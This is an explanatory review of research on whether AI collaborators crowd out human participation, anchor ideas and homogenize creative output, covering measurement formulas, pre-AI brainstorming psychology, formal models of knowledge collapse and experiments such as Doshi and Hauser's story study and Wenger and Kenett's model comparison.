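# When AI collaborators crowd out human contributions in joint problem solving

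## What crowding out means and why theory expects it

In joint problem solving, at least one person and one AI system contribute to solving the same problem. The AI is usually a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. It can offer a few suggestions on request or take part in the team's conversation, in which case it counts as an AI teammate. Crowding out happens when the AI's contributions reduce the amount, variety or influence of the human ones. Economists use the same term when public spending displaces private investment. In both cases, the total can grow while one part of it shrinks.

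*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from a Google DeepMind experiment. Participants recruited online were put into groups of three and had five minutes of text chat, with a language model as facilitator, to agree on how to split a real donation between three charities. In one conversation, participants named Bear, Badger and Alligator had to divide the money between two animal charities and a housing charity for orphans. Bear opened with 40% for each animal charity and 20% for the orphans. Alligator had chosen 50% for each animal charity but was happy to change. The facilitator, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, restated both splits and asked whether the orphans should get anything. Nine seconds later, Bear offered to go up to 50% for each animal charity. The facilitator then proposed 50/50/0, invited anyone to argue for a small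 symbolic share for the orphans, and asked the members to confirm. It announced a unanimous decision less than three minutes after the start.

It is hard to tell whether the AI crowded anyone out here, because all three people had favoured the animal charities in their private allocations before the chat. Parisi and colleagues also chose the transcript to illustrate convergence led by a facilitator, so it may not be typical. Still, three different effects could be present in it, and much of the confusion in this field comes from treating them as one.

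### Three effects

Participation is a member's share of the group's conversation or work. When Gemini facilitated groups under this set-up, the three people together wrote an average of 116 words per conversation, and Gemini wrote 539.

Anchoring means staying close to an idea or answer because one saw it first. In the charity chat, Alligator's figure persisted, and the facilitator repeated it in each of its last five messages. Parisi and colleagues suspect that this happened more widely, and that facilitators could make an outlying proposal the focus of the remaining discussion by restating participants' proposed splits.

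Homogenization means that different people or groups produce more similar outputs than they would have without AI. Researchers can detect it only by comparing the decisions of many groups, not from a single transcript. How much those decisions differ from group to group is called collective diversity.

These effects can easily occur separately. A person can send as many messages as ever but discuss only the AI's first suggestion, which is anchoring without a drop in participation. A team can talk less because the AI has taken over the routine talk and still arrive at an idea that no other team has. Anchoring doesn't have to narrow the pool of ideas either, because if the AI gives each team a different starting idea and each team sticks to its own, the pool stays as wide as the set of starting ideas. And people who work hard and explore widely can still end up with similar ideas if they all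 explore the same suggestions.

Contributions can each be good and still cover a narrow range of ideas. In Doshi and Hauser's story-writing experiment, AI ideas made individual stories better but made the stories as a set more alike, and *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) finds the same trade-off across several fields. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (Mikeda, 2026) proposes that users fail to notice this because current interfaces don't show them other people's texts. Writers can therefore check whether their own text is well made, but not whether someone else would have got much the same text from the same tool. This hypothesis draws on other people's experiments, and nobody has yet tested it directly.

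### How researchers measure them

Participation is the easiest of the three to count. If member i writes wᵢ words, that member's share is

sᵢ = wᵢ / Σⱼ wⱼ

and the same formula works for messages, turns or proposals. The unit matters a good deal. In the Gemini groups the model produced 82% of the words but only 37% of the turns, because its messages were so long. To describe how uneven a whole group is, Parisi and colleagues take the variance of the members' turn counts. Others use the Gini coefficient, familiar from studies of income:

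G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

Here xᵢ is a member's message count, n the number of members and x̄ their average. G is zero when everyone contributes equally. A group whose three members send ten, four and one messages has a G of 0.4. *Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates* (2025), an experiment that put AI teammates into groups of learners, reports 1 − G as an equality score, so higher values mean more equal contributions. None of these numbers measures influence. Alligator wrote very little in the charity chat, but the group adopted Alligator's split.

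For the variety of ideas there is a choice between counting and calculating. The simplest count is the share of non-overlapping ideas,

u = N₁ / N

where N is the number of ideas in the pool and N₁ the number that only one person or group came up with. If ten people offer one idea each and three of those ideas are the same, seven do not overlap and u is 70%. Somebody has to decide when two ideas are "the same", and a strict judge and a lenient one will get different answers. The share also tends to fall as a pool grows, since every extra idea is another chance of a match, so only pools of equal size bear comparison.

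Semantic similarity avoids the judge. A program converts each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers placed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their lists, cos(vᵢ, vⱼ) = vᵢ·vⱼ / (|vᵢ||vⱼ|), which is 1 when the two point in the same direction. The mean over a pool of n texts is

S = [2 / (n(n − 1))] × Σ cos(vᵢ, vⱼ), over all pairs i < j

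Four texts make six pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. A higher S means a more homogeneous pool, and some researchers report 1 − S as diversity. The method takes little effort and is repeatable, but embeddings pick up style as well as substance, so different ideas written in the same chatbot style may score as more similar than they are. Because S is an average, a pool that splits into two tight clusters can also have the same S as one that spreads out evenly.

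When researchers can sort projects into distinct approaches, they can use Shannon entropy, a measure from information theory of how spread out a distribution is:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

with pᵢ as the share of people on approach i. Take nine researchers who follow nine different approaches. Every pᵢ is 1/9 and H is log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. Now let seven of them settle on one approach while the other two keep one each. The crowded approach adds 0.282 bits and the two lonely ones add 0.704 between them, which makes about 0.99. Raising 2 to the power H converts bits back into an effective number of equally popular approaches: nine in the first case, about two in the second, even though three approaches survive. Researchers who run AI agents in parallel call a drop of this kind entropy collapse. The measure is blind to distance, however. Nine small variations on one method count as nine approaches if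 the person doing the sorting sorts finely enough.

### Mechanisms that psychologists knew before AI

Most of the reasons to expect crowding out come from experiments that predate language models, in which other people or an experimenter's examples played the role that AI now plays.

One reason to expect crowding out is that people tend to reuse features of examples they have seen. In *Constraining effects of examples in a creative generation task* (Smith, Ward and Schumacher, 1993), people imagined and sketched new members of an invented category, some of them after seeing three examples. In all three experiments, the people who had seen examples were more likely to include features of those examples in their designs. *How Examples May (and May Not) Constrain Creativity* (Marsh et al., 1996) found the same effect in three more experiments. Design researchers call this fixation, after a 1991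 study by Jansson and Smith in which engineering students who had seen a sample device tended to reuse its elements, even flawed ones. If fixation also applies to AI suggestions, they should influence people more when read before thinking about the problem than when read afterwards. People should also borrow specific features that can be traced to the suggestion. Fixation gives no reason to expect fewer ideas, since a person can copy a feature into many designs as easily as into a few.

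Production blocking reduces the number of ideas a group produces, because only one member can speak at a time and the others must wait. Diehl and Stroebe (1987), in *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups*, isolated this effect by asking groups of four students for ways to reduce unemployment in Germany. Each student sat in a separate room with a microphone and four lights that showed who was talking. Some groups could speak only when all the lights were off, while others were told to ignore the lights. Groups that ignored the lights produced about 103 different ideas in fifteen minutes, close to the 106 from people who brainstormed alone in the usual way. Groups that had to wait for the lights produced 46, or 38 if they could also hear one another. Ordinary talking groups produced 56.

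Each condition had only three groups of four, but the gap is so wide that this hardly matters. The groups also had enough time, since talk filled just 73% of the session. In *Production blocking and idea generation*, Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx proposed that the delay between having an idea and voicing it interferes with thinking of the next one, and they simulated such delays for individuals at computer terminals. If they are right, people should produce fewer ideas when an AI talks aloud, or when a chat window locks while the AI writes its answer. Their explanation predicts no such loss in a chat where everyone can type at once, so any loss there would need another explanation, such as the time people spend reading what the AI wrote.

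Social loafing is a loss of motivation in which people put in less effort because nobody can tell who did what, or because they think the group will manage without them. Diehl and Stroebe review the evidence. Latané and others found sizeable losses of effort when people clapped and shouted in groups. Kerr and Bruun showed in 1983 that the losses depend on the task. When only the best score in a group counted, people who thought they were weak worked less, and when only the worst score counted, people who thought they were strong worked less. Harkins and Petty had people put written ideas into a common box, and those who believed each member was working on a different object wrote more than those who believed everyone had the same one.

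An AI partner fits this description rather well. It makes a person's part look dispensable, especially to people who rate themselves below it, and especially where only the best answer counts. The remedy would then be to give people a part that the AI does not touch. However, Diehl and Stroebe found that loafing was a minor cause of lost output in brainstorming groups. Their third experiment varied whether participants expected a personal or a collective assessment, and whether they expected judges to evaluate their ideas. Working in a group instead of alone still accounted for more than 70% of the variation in output. Their explanation is that calling out ideas takes little effort, so people gain little by shirking. By that reasoning, loafing should matter more when the human part is laborious, like checking a long calculation, than when it only involves offering suggestions.

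Deferring to an abler partner is close to loafing and may be the same thing. In 1969, Collaros and Anderson told some brainstormers that all the other members of their group had experience of such groups, told others that one unidentified member had, and told the rest nothing. Those told nothing produced the most ideas, while those told that all the others were experienced produced the fewest and reported the most reluctance to speak. Collaros and Anderson attributed this to inhibition, but Diehl and Stroebe prefer the simpler explanation that people saw no need to contribute when better-qualified members were present. When the partner is an AI, letting people contribute privately should bring out their ideas if they hold back for fear of looking foolish, but will change nothing if they hold back because the AI seems able to handle the problem.

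### Many users, similar models

Users can converge without any of this psychology. *Variance reduction in output from generative AI* (2025) argues that generative models regress towards the mean, so their output varies less than the underlying real-world distribution. People who rely on that output would then drift towards the same average. Before modelling the problem, *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (2024) raises the obvious objection that users can type in whatever they like, so it is far from clear why two users of the same tool should get similar results.

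*Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023) offers an explanation in which every user behaves sensibly. In its model, each user has a personal preference and can put effort into describing it to the AI, which returns its best guess based on what the user told it. Users whose tastes are near the average accept the default output because fixing the small mismatch is not worth the effort. Users with more unusual tastes give longer descriptions, and those with the most unusual tastes find it easier to do the work alone. The users in between, whose tastes are too unusual for the default but not unusual enough to make working alone easier, end up with the output furthest from what they wanted.

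A standard identity shows why the pool must narrow. If θ is what a user really wants and s is what the user tells the AI, then

Var(θ) = Var(E[θ|s]) + E[Var(θ|s)]

When closeness is measured by squared error, the AI's best guess is E[θ|s]. The variance of these guesses is lower than the variance of users' actual preferences by exactly the variation that users didn't communicate. Castro and colleagues prove the corresponding result for their own model when everyone uses the AI. They also show that if users can choose to work without it, the variance of outputs stays above a positive lower bound, even when each new AI learns from the output of the last. The theory predicts that users' outputs will become less similar when explaining oneself takes less effort, and will be most similar in tasks where speed matters more than personal expression.

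### What a narrow pool costs

As a hypothetical example, suppose ten teams work on one problem independently and each has a 10% chance of solving it. All ten fail with probability 0.9¹⁰, about 35%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%. Now suppose every team consults the same AI, which steers them all to the same attempt, with a 20% chance of working. Each team's chance of success has doubled, and the expected number of successful teams has risen from one to two. But the teams now succeed or fail together, so the chance that anyone solves the problem has dropped to 20%.

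The loss disappears if the shared attempt has more than a 65% chance of success. It can also disappear at a much lower chance if the teams' attempts only partly overlap. With k different, independent attempts at 20% each, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8ᵏ, which is 36% for two attempts, 59% for four and 67% for five. Ten teams that split into five pairs, each pair with its own approach, therefore do slightly better than the ten independent teams did without AI. If seven teams converge on the 20% attempt and three keep their own 10% attempts, the chance is 42%. If the AI could raise every team to 20% without making any two attempts alike, the chance would be 89%, which is perhaps the fairer baseline for measuring the loss from convergence.

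This calculation depends on two assumptions. The first is that a single success is enough, as with a proof or a vaccine. If the average result matters instead, as when ten clinics each treat their own patients, doubling everyone's odds is simply a gain. The second is that the teams were independent to begin with. Real scientists read the same journals and went to the same graduate schools, so the true starting point is below 65% and there is less diversity for the AI to reduce.

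### Formal models of shared knowledge

The ten-team sum covers a single round. Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, asks what happens to a community's stock of knowledge over many rounds. The truth in his simulation is a bell-shaped curve with long tails, the tails standing for rare or eccentric knowledge. In every round 25 people decide whether to pay the full price for a draw from the whole curve, to pay less for an AI-assisted draw that can only come from the middle, or not to draw at all. Public knowledge is a smoothed picture of the latest hundred draws. Anyone whose draw moves that picture closer to the truth earns a reward, so people have a reason to go back to the tails when others neglect them. Peterson then measures the distance between the public picture p and the truth q with the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 for identical curves to 1 for curves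 with nothing in common:

d(p, q) = (1/√2) × √∫(√p − √q)² dx

When the AI-assisted draw costs as much as a full one, the final distance from the truth is 0.09. When it is 20% cheaper, the distance is 0.22, which Peterson reports as 2.3 times as far. At half price, the distance is 0.40.

Those figures depend on the simulation's settings. By default, the AI never reaches further than 0.75 standard deviations from the mean, which excludes more than two fifths of cases on a bell-shaped curve and is a harsh assumption about what a language model can supply. When Peterson extends the limit to two standard deviations, the harm is minimal. The steady worsening also requires a turnover of generations, in which newcomers mistake existing public knowledge for the full range of what there is to know. Without turnover, the tails get thinner and then stay as they are. The harm is also smaller if people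 notice quickly enough that tail knowledge has become valuable, because they then seek it out. The simulation gives a coherent account of how easy access to AI could narrow what a community knows, but it doesn't estimate how much this has happened.

In Peterson's model, people choose between sources. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026), they choose how hard to work, which is closer to crowding out in the strict sense. Their effort produces both knowledge about their own situation and a small contribution to shared knowledge. AI advice replaces the first, so people sensibly put in less effort and contribute less to the second. Everyone makes better decisions today, but shared knowledge shrinks, and if the advice is accurate enough, shared knowledge can eventually disappear. That outcome requires human effort to be sufficiently elastic, meaning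 that people cut back sharply once the AI meets their immediate needs. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) criticizes summaries of the model for often omitting this condition. Experiments on effort can provide evidence on whether it holds.

### The choice of baseline

Crowding out means that a person contributes less with AI than in the comparison condition, so every finding about it depends on which comparison the experimenter chooses. The most common one is between a person working with AI and a person working alone. It suits the question of how AI changes an individual's work, but the pair's combined output can rise even when the person contributes less, so researchers have to count the person's own ideas separately.

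Brainstorming researchers found the same problem seventy years ago. Alex Osborn, who popularised brainstorming, had claimed that the average person thinks up twice as many ideas in a group as alone. Taylor, Berry and Block tested this in 1958 by having people work separately, then pooling the ideas of four of them and counting repeated ideas once. These "nominal groups" produced nearly twice as many different ideas as real groups of the same size. Of the 22 experiments that Diehl and Stroebe list, 18 found that nominal groups did better. The four that found no difference all used pairs, so the result may not apply to one person working with one chatbot. An equivalent test for AI would pool the ideas that a person and an AI produce separately, remove duplicates, and compare the result with what they produce together.

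An organisation considering an AI teammate would naturally compare a team that has one with an all-human team, but the comparison depends on whether the AI joins the team or replaces a member. In their second study, Parisi and colleagues compared groups of three people with and without an added AI facilitator. The groups without AI wrote 134 words per conversation. With a facilitator that summarised the discussion, the people wrote 128 words and the AI wrote 186. The human share of the words fell from 100% to 41%, although people wrote only about 4% less, which is within the noise, and took 14 turns instead of 15. Adding a talkative member lowers the others' combined share even if they write as much as before.

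Replacing a person with an AI brings the opposite problem. *Measuring Inclusion in Interaction* (2026) compares teams of two people and an AI with teams of three people, and finds word counts significantly more uneven in the teams with the AI. That could mean that the two people wrote less, or only that the AI wrote a lot. Totals are also misleading here. If three people send five messages each and an AI replaces one of them, human messages drop from fifteen to ten even though the other two still send five each. Messages per person is the more useful figure in such a design.

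## Experiments with one person and an AI: the range of ideas

### Short stories with ideas from GPT-4

The best-known experiment on homogenization used very short stories. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) recruited 293 people in the United Kingdom through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They asked each person to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults, and randomly assigned the setting (the open seas, the jungle or another planet) and the amount of AI help available. Ninety-five writers worked alone, 100 could request one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, and 98 could request up to five. Most writers who were offered ideas requested at least one (82 of the 100 and 93 of the 98). The page blocked copying and pasting, so they had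 to write the story themselves.

Another 600 people then read about six stories each and rated them on nine-point scales, before learning whether the writer had had help. Novelty combined ratings of how novel, original and rare a story was. Usefulness meant roughly whether the story suited its readers and could become a published book. Writers offered one idea scored 5.4% higher on novelty and 3.7% higher on usefulness than unaided writers. Those offered five scored 8.1% higher on novelty and 9.0% higher on usefulness. These gains are modest, the largest being less than half a point.

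The gains went mainly to less creative writers. Before writing, everyone had taken the Divergent Association Task, a quick creativity test that asks for ten words as different from one another as possible. Among low scorers, the offer of five AI ideas raised the stories' novelty by 10.7% and their usefulness by 11.5%, making them about as good as high scorers' stories. High scorers gained almost nothing, and Doshi and Hauser found no evidence that AI ideas made the best stories better than those creative people wrote alone.

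The homogenization score was the cosine similarity between a story's embedding and the average embedding of all the other stories in its group, multiplied by 100. Offering writers one AI idea raised this score by 0.87 points, and offering five raised it by 0.72. The scores of the unaided stories spanned a range of 8.10 points, so the increases amount to 10.7% and 8.9% of that range. Both increases are under one point on a scale of 100, so the first figure does not mean that stories became 10.7% more similar.

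The range is also an unreliable measure, because the two most extreme stories out of 95 determine it. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, express the one-idea result as 0.56 standard deviations of the unaided group. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 71% of the stories in the one-idea group were closer to their group's average than the typical unaided story was to its own. That shift is noticeable, but many unaided stories were still more conventional than many aided ones.

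The stories seem to have converged because they followed the AI's ideas. On the same scale of 100, stories by writers offered one idea were 4.3 points closer to an AI idea than unaided stories were to a randomly chosen AI idea about the same setting. The AI's ideas were also likely to be similar, because writers couldn't word their own requests and everyone with the same setting sent GPT-4 the same one-line prompt. In the model by Castro and colleagues, outputs converge to the extent that users don't state their preferences, and these writers had no way to state theirs.

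Doshi and Hauser see a potential social dilemma. A writer who learns that AI ideas earn better ratings has good reason to use more of them, but readers and publishers bear the loss of variety.

### Product ideas from ChatGPT

People ordinarily write their own prompts, but this may add less variety to their ideas than one would expect. Byung Cheol Lee and Jaeyeon Chung ran experiments in which people did creative tasks with ChatGPT, with a web search or with no help, and found that the ChatGPT answers were the most creative. Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch reanalyzed the data from five experiments to see how much the answers overlapped. According to Knowledge at Wharton, their business school's publication, many participants had given ChatGPT similar prompts, and Meincke and colleagues think this explains some of the overlap.

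One task was to invent a toy from a brick and a fan. Only 6% of ChatGPT users' ideas were unique, compared with 100% of ideas from people without AI. Nine participants, working independently, named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

This was the extreme case. *New in Nature*, a summary from the Mack Institute, the Wharton centre where Meincke is a fellow, presents it as "one striking example". Across all five experiments, ChatGPT users' ideas were significantly less diverse in 37 of 45 statistical comparisons. Chance would produce two or three significant results in 45, so the pattern is real, but the comparisons aren't 45 separate confirmations because they reuse five sets of answers. One experiment showed no clear drop in diversity. Meincke and colleagues suggest that its task was so constrained that people's ideas had little room to differ even without ChatGPT.

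### Average effects across many experiments

A more typical figure comes from meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. Researchers compare studies that use different scales by dividing the difference between two groups' averages by the standard deviation within the groups. The result is an effect size called d, or g when it is corrected for small samples.

In the larger analysis of homogenization, *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (2026), de Rooij and Biskjaer pooled 61 effect sizes from 19 studies. Several effects often came from the same study, so they used a three-level model, which treats those effects as related rather than independent. *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), their conference paper on the analysis, reports an average effect of d = 0.334, which is small by the usual conventions. If similarity follows a bell curve, about 63%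 of AI-aided work would be more similar to other people's than the average unaided piece is. The result held up in their sensitivity analyses, and publication bias (the tendency for striking results to be published more often than null results) did not explain it.

The effect varied with the kind of task. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) describes four categories: open-ended divergent thinking, such as listing uses for a paperclip; idea generation for a defined problem, such as improving public transport; writing; and visual art. The effect was strongest in idea generation, and de Rooij and Biskjaer found no strong evidence of differences between the other three.

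This seems to contradict Meincke and colleagues, who said a tight constraint explained why only one of their experiments showed no drop in the range of ideas. Both could be right if the drop is largest for moderately constrained tasks. With a very loose task the model has many plausible answers, and with a very tight one people have few even on their own. In between, as with the brick and the fan, the model may tend towards one answer while people working alone would give varied ones. Nobody has yet varied the tightness of a task in steps to check this.

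De Rooij and Biskjaer also found a small effect outside the laboratory, in comparisons of essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common. They found some signs that convergence persists after people stop using AI. Each result is based on a small number of studies.

*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), the earlier meta-analysis, gives a much larger figure. It covers 28 studies with 8,214 participants. AI alone was about as creative as people alone (g = −0.05), and people with AI were somewhat more creative than people without it (g = 0.27, 95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.53). The benefit again went to those with the least expertise. Laypeople improved by 0.65, while participants from universities and businesses showed no clear gain.

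The average effect on diversity was g = −0.86, with an interval from −1.33 to −0.40. This is about three times the size of the 0.27 gain in quality, but it rests on less evidence. Only four of the 28 studies, with 1,017 participants, measured diversity, and two of their six effects come from Doshi and Hauser's stories. One of the four compared stories by 59 people with stories by 60 models, so it doesn't seem to have tested people working with AI. Without one outlying result, the estimate shrinks to −0.66. Holzner and colleagues also had too few studies to test for publication bias in the diversity results.

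The estimate stays negative whichever result is left out, so its direction is secure. De Rooij and Biskjaer's 0.334 is the better guide to the size of the effect, because they had about five times as many studies that measured similarity and could check for missing studies.

### How a small average fits with 6% against 100%

Part of the answer is that experiments differ. In the analysis by Holzner and colleagues, the true effects appear to vary between experiments with a standard deviation of about 0.56. Given an average of −0.86, it would be unsurprising for one experiment to show almost no loss of variety and another to show nearly double the average loss. The results for the brick and the fan could fall at one end of this range without being due to chance or representative of experiments in general.

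The measures also behave differently. Suppose 50 people each offer one idea, and any two ideas have a 1% chance of being the same. An idea is unique if none of the other 49 matches it, which happens with probability 0.99⁴⁹, or 61%. If the chance of a match rises to 5%, the probability that an idea is unique falls to 0.95⁴⁹, or 8%.

The average similarity barely changes. If matching ideas have a cosine similarity of 0.9 and different ideas one of 0.4, the average over all pairs rises from 0.405 to 0.425. The same change in behaviour therefore looks like a collapse when researchers count unique ideas and like a small shift when they average similarities. Both numbers are correct, but the share of unique ideas matters more to a firm that wants one product nobody else has thought of, while the average better describes how similar the ideas are across the whole pool.

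### Why a different chatbot gives similar ideas

If convergence came from everyone using ChatGPT, people could avoid it by using different models. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, tested whether that would work by giving three creativity tests to 22 models and 102 people. One test asks for unusual uses for an everyday object such as a fork. Another, Forward Flow, starts from a word such as "snow" and asks for a chain of up to 20 words, each prompted by the one before. The third is the ten-word task that Doshi and Hauser also used.

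For the main comparison, Wenger and Kenett kept only seven models, each from a different company, so that related models, such as versions of Meta's Llama, wouldn't inflate the similarity. They measured the distance between answers to the same prompt as one minus their cosine similarity. A higher number means more varied answers.

| Test | Seven models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative uses | 0.459 | 0.738 |
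| Alternative uses, one-word answers only | 0.708 | 0.850 |
| Forward Flow | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Ten unrelated words | 0.665 | 0.819 |

Wenger and Kenett found that the models were about as original as the people when scored individually, but the models' answers were much more alike on every test. The one-word row is their strictest control because sentence structure and length can hardly affect how similar single words are. The models' answers were still more alike there, but the difference was only half as large as in the row above. Whether the models came from the same company mattered little. Five Llama models differed from one another by 0.441 on average, compared with 0.445 for unrelated models, a difference well within chance.

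The most likely cause is shared training data. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) lists several things that leading models share: large collections of web pages such as Common Crawl, the same basic architecture and training goal of predicting the next word, and overlapping methods of fine-tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Each could plausibly contribute, but comparing finished commercial models can't separate their effects.

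Making the models more random does not solve the problem. A language model gives every possible next word a score z and turns the scores into probabilities with

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where T is a setting called temperature. Take a hypothetical choice between an obvious word with a probability of 90%, a fresh but sensible one with 9%, and a nonsensical one with 1%. Doubling T from 1 to 2 changes these to about 70%, 22% and 7%. The fresh word is now more than twice as likely, but the nonsensical one is seven times as likely, and the model faces such a choice at every step. Over 20 words, the chance of avoiding nonsense altogether drops from 82% to 21%. Wenger and Kenett ran into this trade-off in practice. As Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models*, reports, higher temperatures made the answers more varied but soon produced gibberish.

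Instructions worked better. Telling the models to be as novel and bold as possible, and promising $200 for the top score, raised their distance on the alternative-uses test from 0.459 to 0.576. Wenger and Kenett call the improvement slight, although it closes about two fifths of the gap with people. Even telling the models to be bland and unoriginal raised the distance, to 0.492. Later experiments have tried to restore variety with other prompts and workflows.

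Nobody in this experiment used a model, so it doesn't directly show what people do with a model's suggestions. Every model also got the same prompt with no background information, while each person could draw on their own life experience. Users who describe their circumstances to a chatbot would presumably get more varied answers than the seven models gave.

### Whether similarity scores measure ideas

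Nearly all these findings depend on embeddings, and in 2026 several groups of researchers challenged what embeddings measure.

Liu and Shu started with an error in Liu's earlier work, which had reported that conservative discussion on Reddit became more uniform after ChatGPT appeared. To test whether length alone could produce such a result, they cut each of 20,000 long comments to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words. With DeBERTa, the encoder (embedding program) from the earlier study, average similarity rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150, although the writers and topics stayed the same. That increase is eight times the effect Liu had reported. When they compared only comments of similar length, the shift specific to conservatives disappeared.

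This matters for the story experiment because the AI-aided stories were 10–17% longer. Liu and Shu therefore re-encoded all 293 stories with three different encoders. The aided stories were still more alike with each encoder, by 0.29 to 0.50 standard deviations on the type of measure Doshi and Hauser used. When Liu and Shu controlled for length with DeBERTa, the effect shrank to 0.21 and narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06).

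Liu and Shu also found that a common correction reverses the result. The correction subtracts the average embedding of all the texts from each one, to remove what they share, and then rescales the remainders to a standard length. After this, the AI-aided stories looked less alike than the unaided ones, by 0.23 to 0.39 standard deviations. Liu and Shu argue convincingly that the correction is at fault. About two thirds of the stories came from the AI groups, so the overall average is close to those stories' embeddings. Subtracting it leaves them with short remainders, and rescaling these magnifies noise. Without the rescaling, the AI-aided stories again looked more alike, by 0.29 to 0.52 standard deviations. The original finding is sound, but a researcher who applied the correction in good faith could have reported the opposite.

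Another objection concerns the baseline for similarity scores. *Artificial Hivemind*, a study by Jiang and colleagues, reported that different models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) points out that two different ideas have a cosine similarity of about 0.7 when they answer the same prompt, so a score near 0.8 can't distinguish shared ideas from a shared prompt and a shared style. Experiments that compare AI users with people working without AI cancel out the prompt's effect, because both groups answer the same prompt. They don't cancel out the effect of style, because only the AI users have been reading a chatbot's prose.

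Researchers disagree about how much style matters. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) compares 25 measures with people's judgments of similarity and concludes that embeddings of whole answers capture content only partly and form hardly at all. If so, style is a smaller problem than critics suppose, and the greater risk is that embeddings miss real overlap in content. *StructSim* (2026) is based on a similar concern, that embeddings are unreliable when two ideas work the same way but are worded differently. Two toys with the same mechanism could then be counted as different ideas, which would make homogenization look smaller than it is.

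The evidence that doesn't rely on embeddings is consistent with the rest. Nine people gave a toy the same name, "Build-a-Breeze Castle". Wenger and Kenett counted shared words and found far more of them among the models' answers than among people's. A reasonable reading is that AI suggestions narrow the range of ideas, and that anyone who reports a precise effect size should also name the encoder used to measure it.

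### Older models and short sessions

The models in these experiments are now several generations old. Doshi and Hauser used GPT-4, Lee and Chung used GPT-3.5, and these two models account for about half of the 127 effect sizes that Holzner and colleagues collected. Newer models are far more capable, but that doesn't mean their output is more varied. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity* finds that between 2024 and 2026, each successive model's responses became more similar to one another, but responses from different models did not. A user who asks one model repeatedly should therefore expect more repetition than before, while switching between models should help about as much as it used to. The story experiment still needs to be repeated with a current model that participants can converse with freely.

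Free conversation with an AI could make people's work either more or less alike. People who explain what they want, reject the first suggestion and ask for something stranger should produce work that differs more. But a writer who returns to the AI for the plot, the dialogue and the ending gives it more influence over the story. Doshi and Hauser suspect that a three-sentence idea would have less influence on a longer story. They also offered no reward for being different, and a novelist or an inventor has much stronger reasons than an online volunteer to avoid doing what everyone else does.

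### Whether better ideas make up for fewer different ones

Some loss of variety may be acceptable in exchange for better ideas. Meincke and colleagues found the overlapping toy ideas in data from Lee and Chung's experiments, which also showed large gains in quality. Prochazka, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A comment on "An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT on Creativity"*, reran the original analysis and got the same main results, with gains in rated creativity ranging from d = 0.32 to 1.88.

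An article from the University of Pennsylvania cites Terwiesch and colleagues' estimate that a person alone thinks of about 20 ideas in an hour, while a person with a chatbot gets 200 in about 15 minutes. The person alone would have five ideas after 15 minutes, so the chatbot session produces more distinct ideas if more than five of its 200 are distinct. The same group suggests that someone working with a language model could write down nearly every idea for a new product within hours. Terwiesch has since warned, more cautiously, that anyone who relies on ChatGPT alone will "soon run out of ideas".

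How much duplication a gain in quality can offset depends on how the ideas are used. Suppose a firm wants only the single best idea, quality follows a bell curve, and duplicates add nothing. The best of ten different ideas is then on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of six is 1.27 above it. If AI help raises every idea by 0.27, the average in Holzner and colleagues' analysis, the firm can lose four of its ten ideas to duplication and still expect an equally good best idea. With a pool of a hundred, it can lose about half. If only seven of the hundred were distinct, much as in the toy task, quality would have to rise by about 1.16 standard deviations, which is a large gain but within the range that Prochazka and colleagues confirmed.

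The calculation assumes that AI improves the best ideas as much as the worst. Doshi and Hauser's results suggest it doesn't, since their weaker writers improved a good deal and their strongest hardly at all. If AI doesn't improve the best ideas, each duplicate makes it less likely that anyone finds an exceptional one. A teacher who wants a readable story from every pupil should still welcome the help, but a publisher looking for one remarkable story has less reason to.

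## Experiments on anchoring, effort and lasting effects

Anchoring experiments directly examine how AI affects each person's thinking, which can't be determined from the similarity of many people's stories or product ideas alone. Researchers give everyone the same problem, show some people a suggestion, withhold or delay it for others, and measure how close each person's ideas come to it. Some people's ideas will resemble the suggestion by coincidence even if they haven't seen it, so researchers count only the extra resemblance among those who saw it as anchoring.

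### Sketching with an image generator

Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*, used a drawing task. Sixty people with experience in visual design, many of them students, had 20 minutes to sketch as many avatars as they could for a kind and caring chatbot. The brief included an example, a robot with 14 distinctive features. Twenty people had only pens and paper, 20 could also search Google Images, and 20 could use Midjourney, a program that generates pictures from written prompts. Two raters counted how many of the robot's features reappeared in each sketch:

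fixation score = features repeated from the example / 14

In the study's statistical model, a typical sketch had an estimated 3.3 of the robot's features when people worked unaided, 4.6 when they could search for images and 4.9 when they could generate them. Both tools increased fixation, but the difference between them is too small to show that generating images is worse than searching for them.

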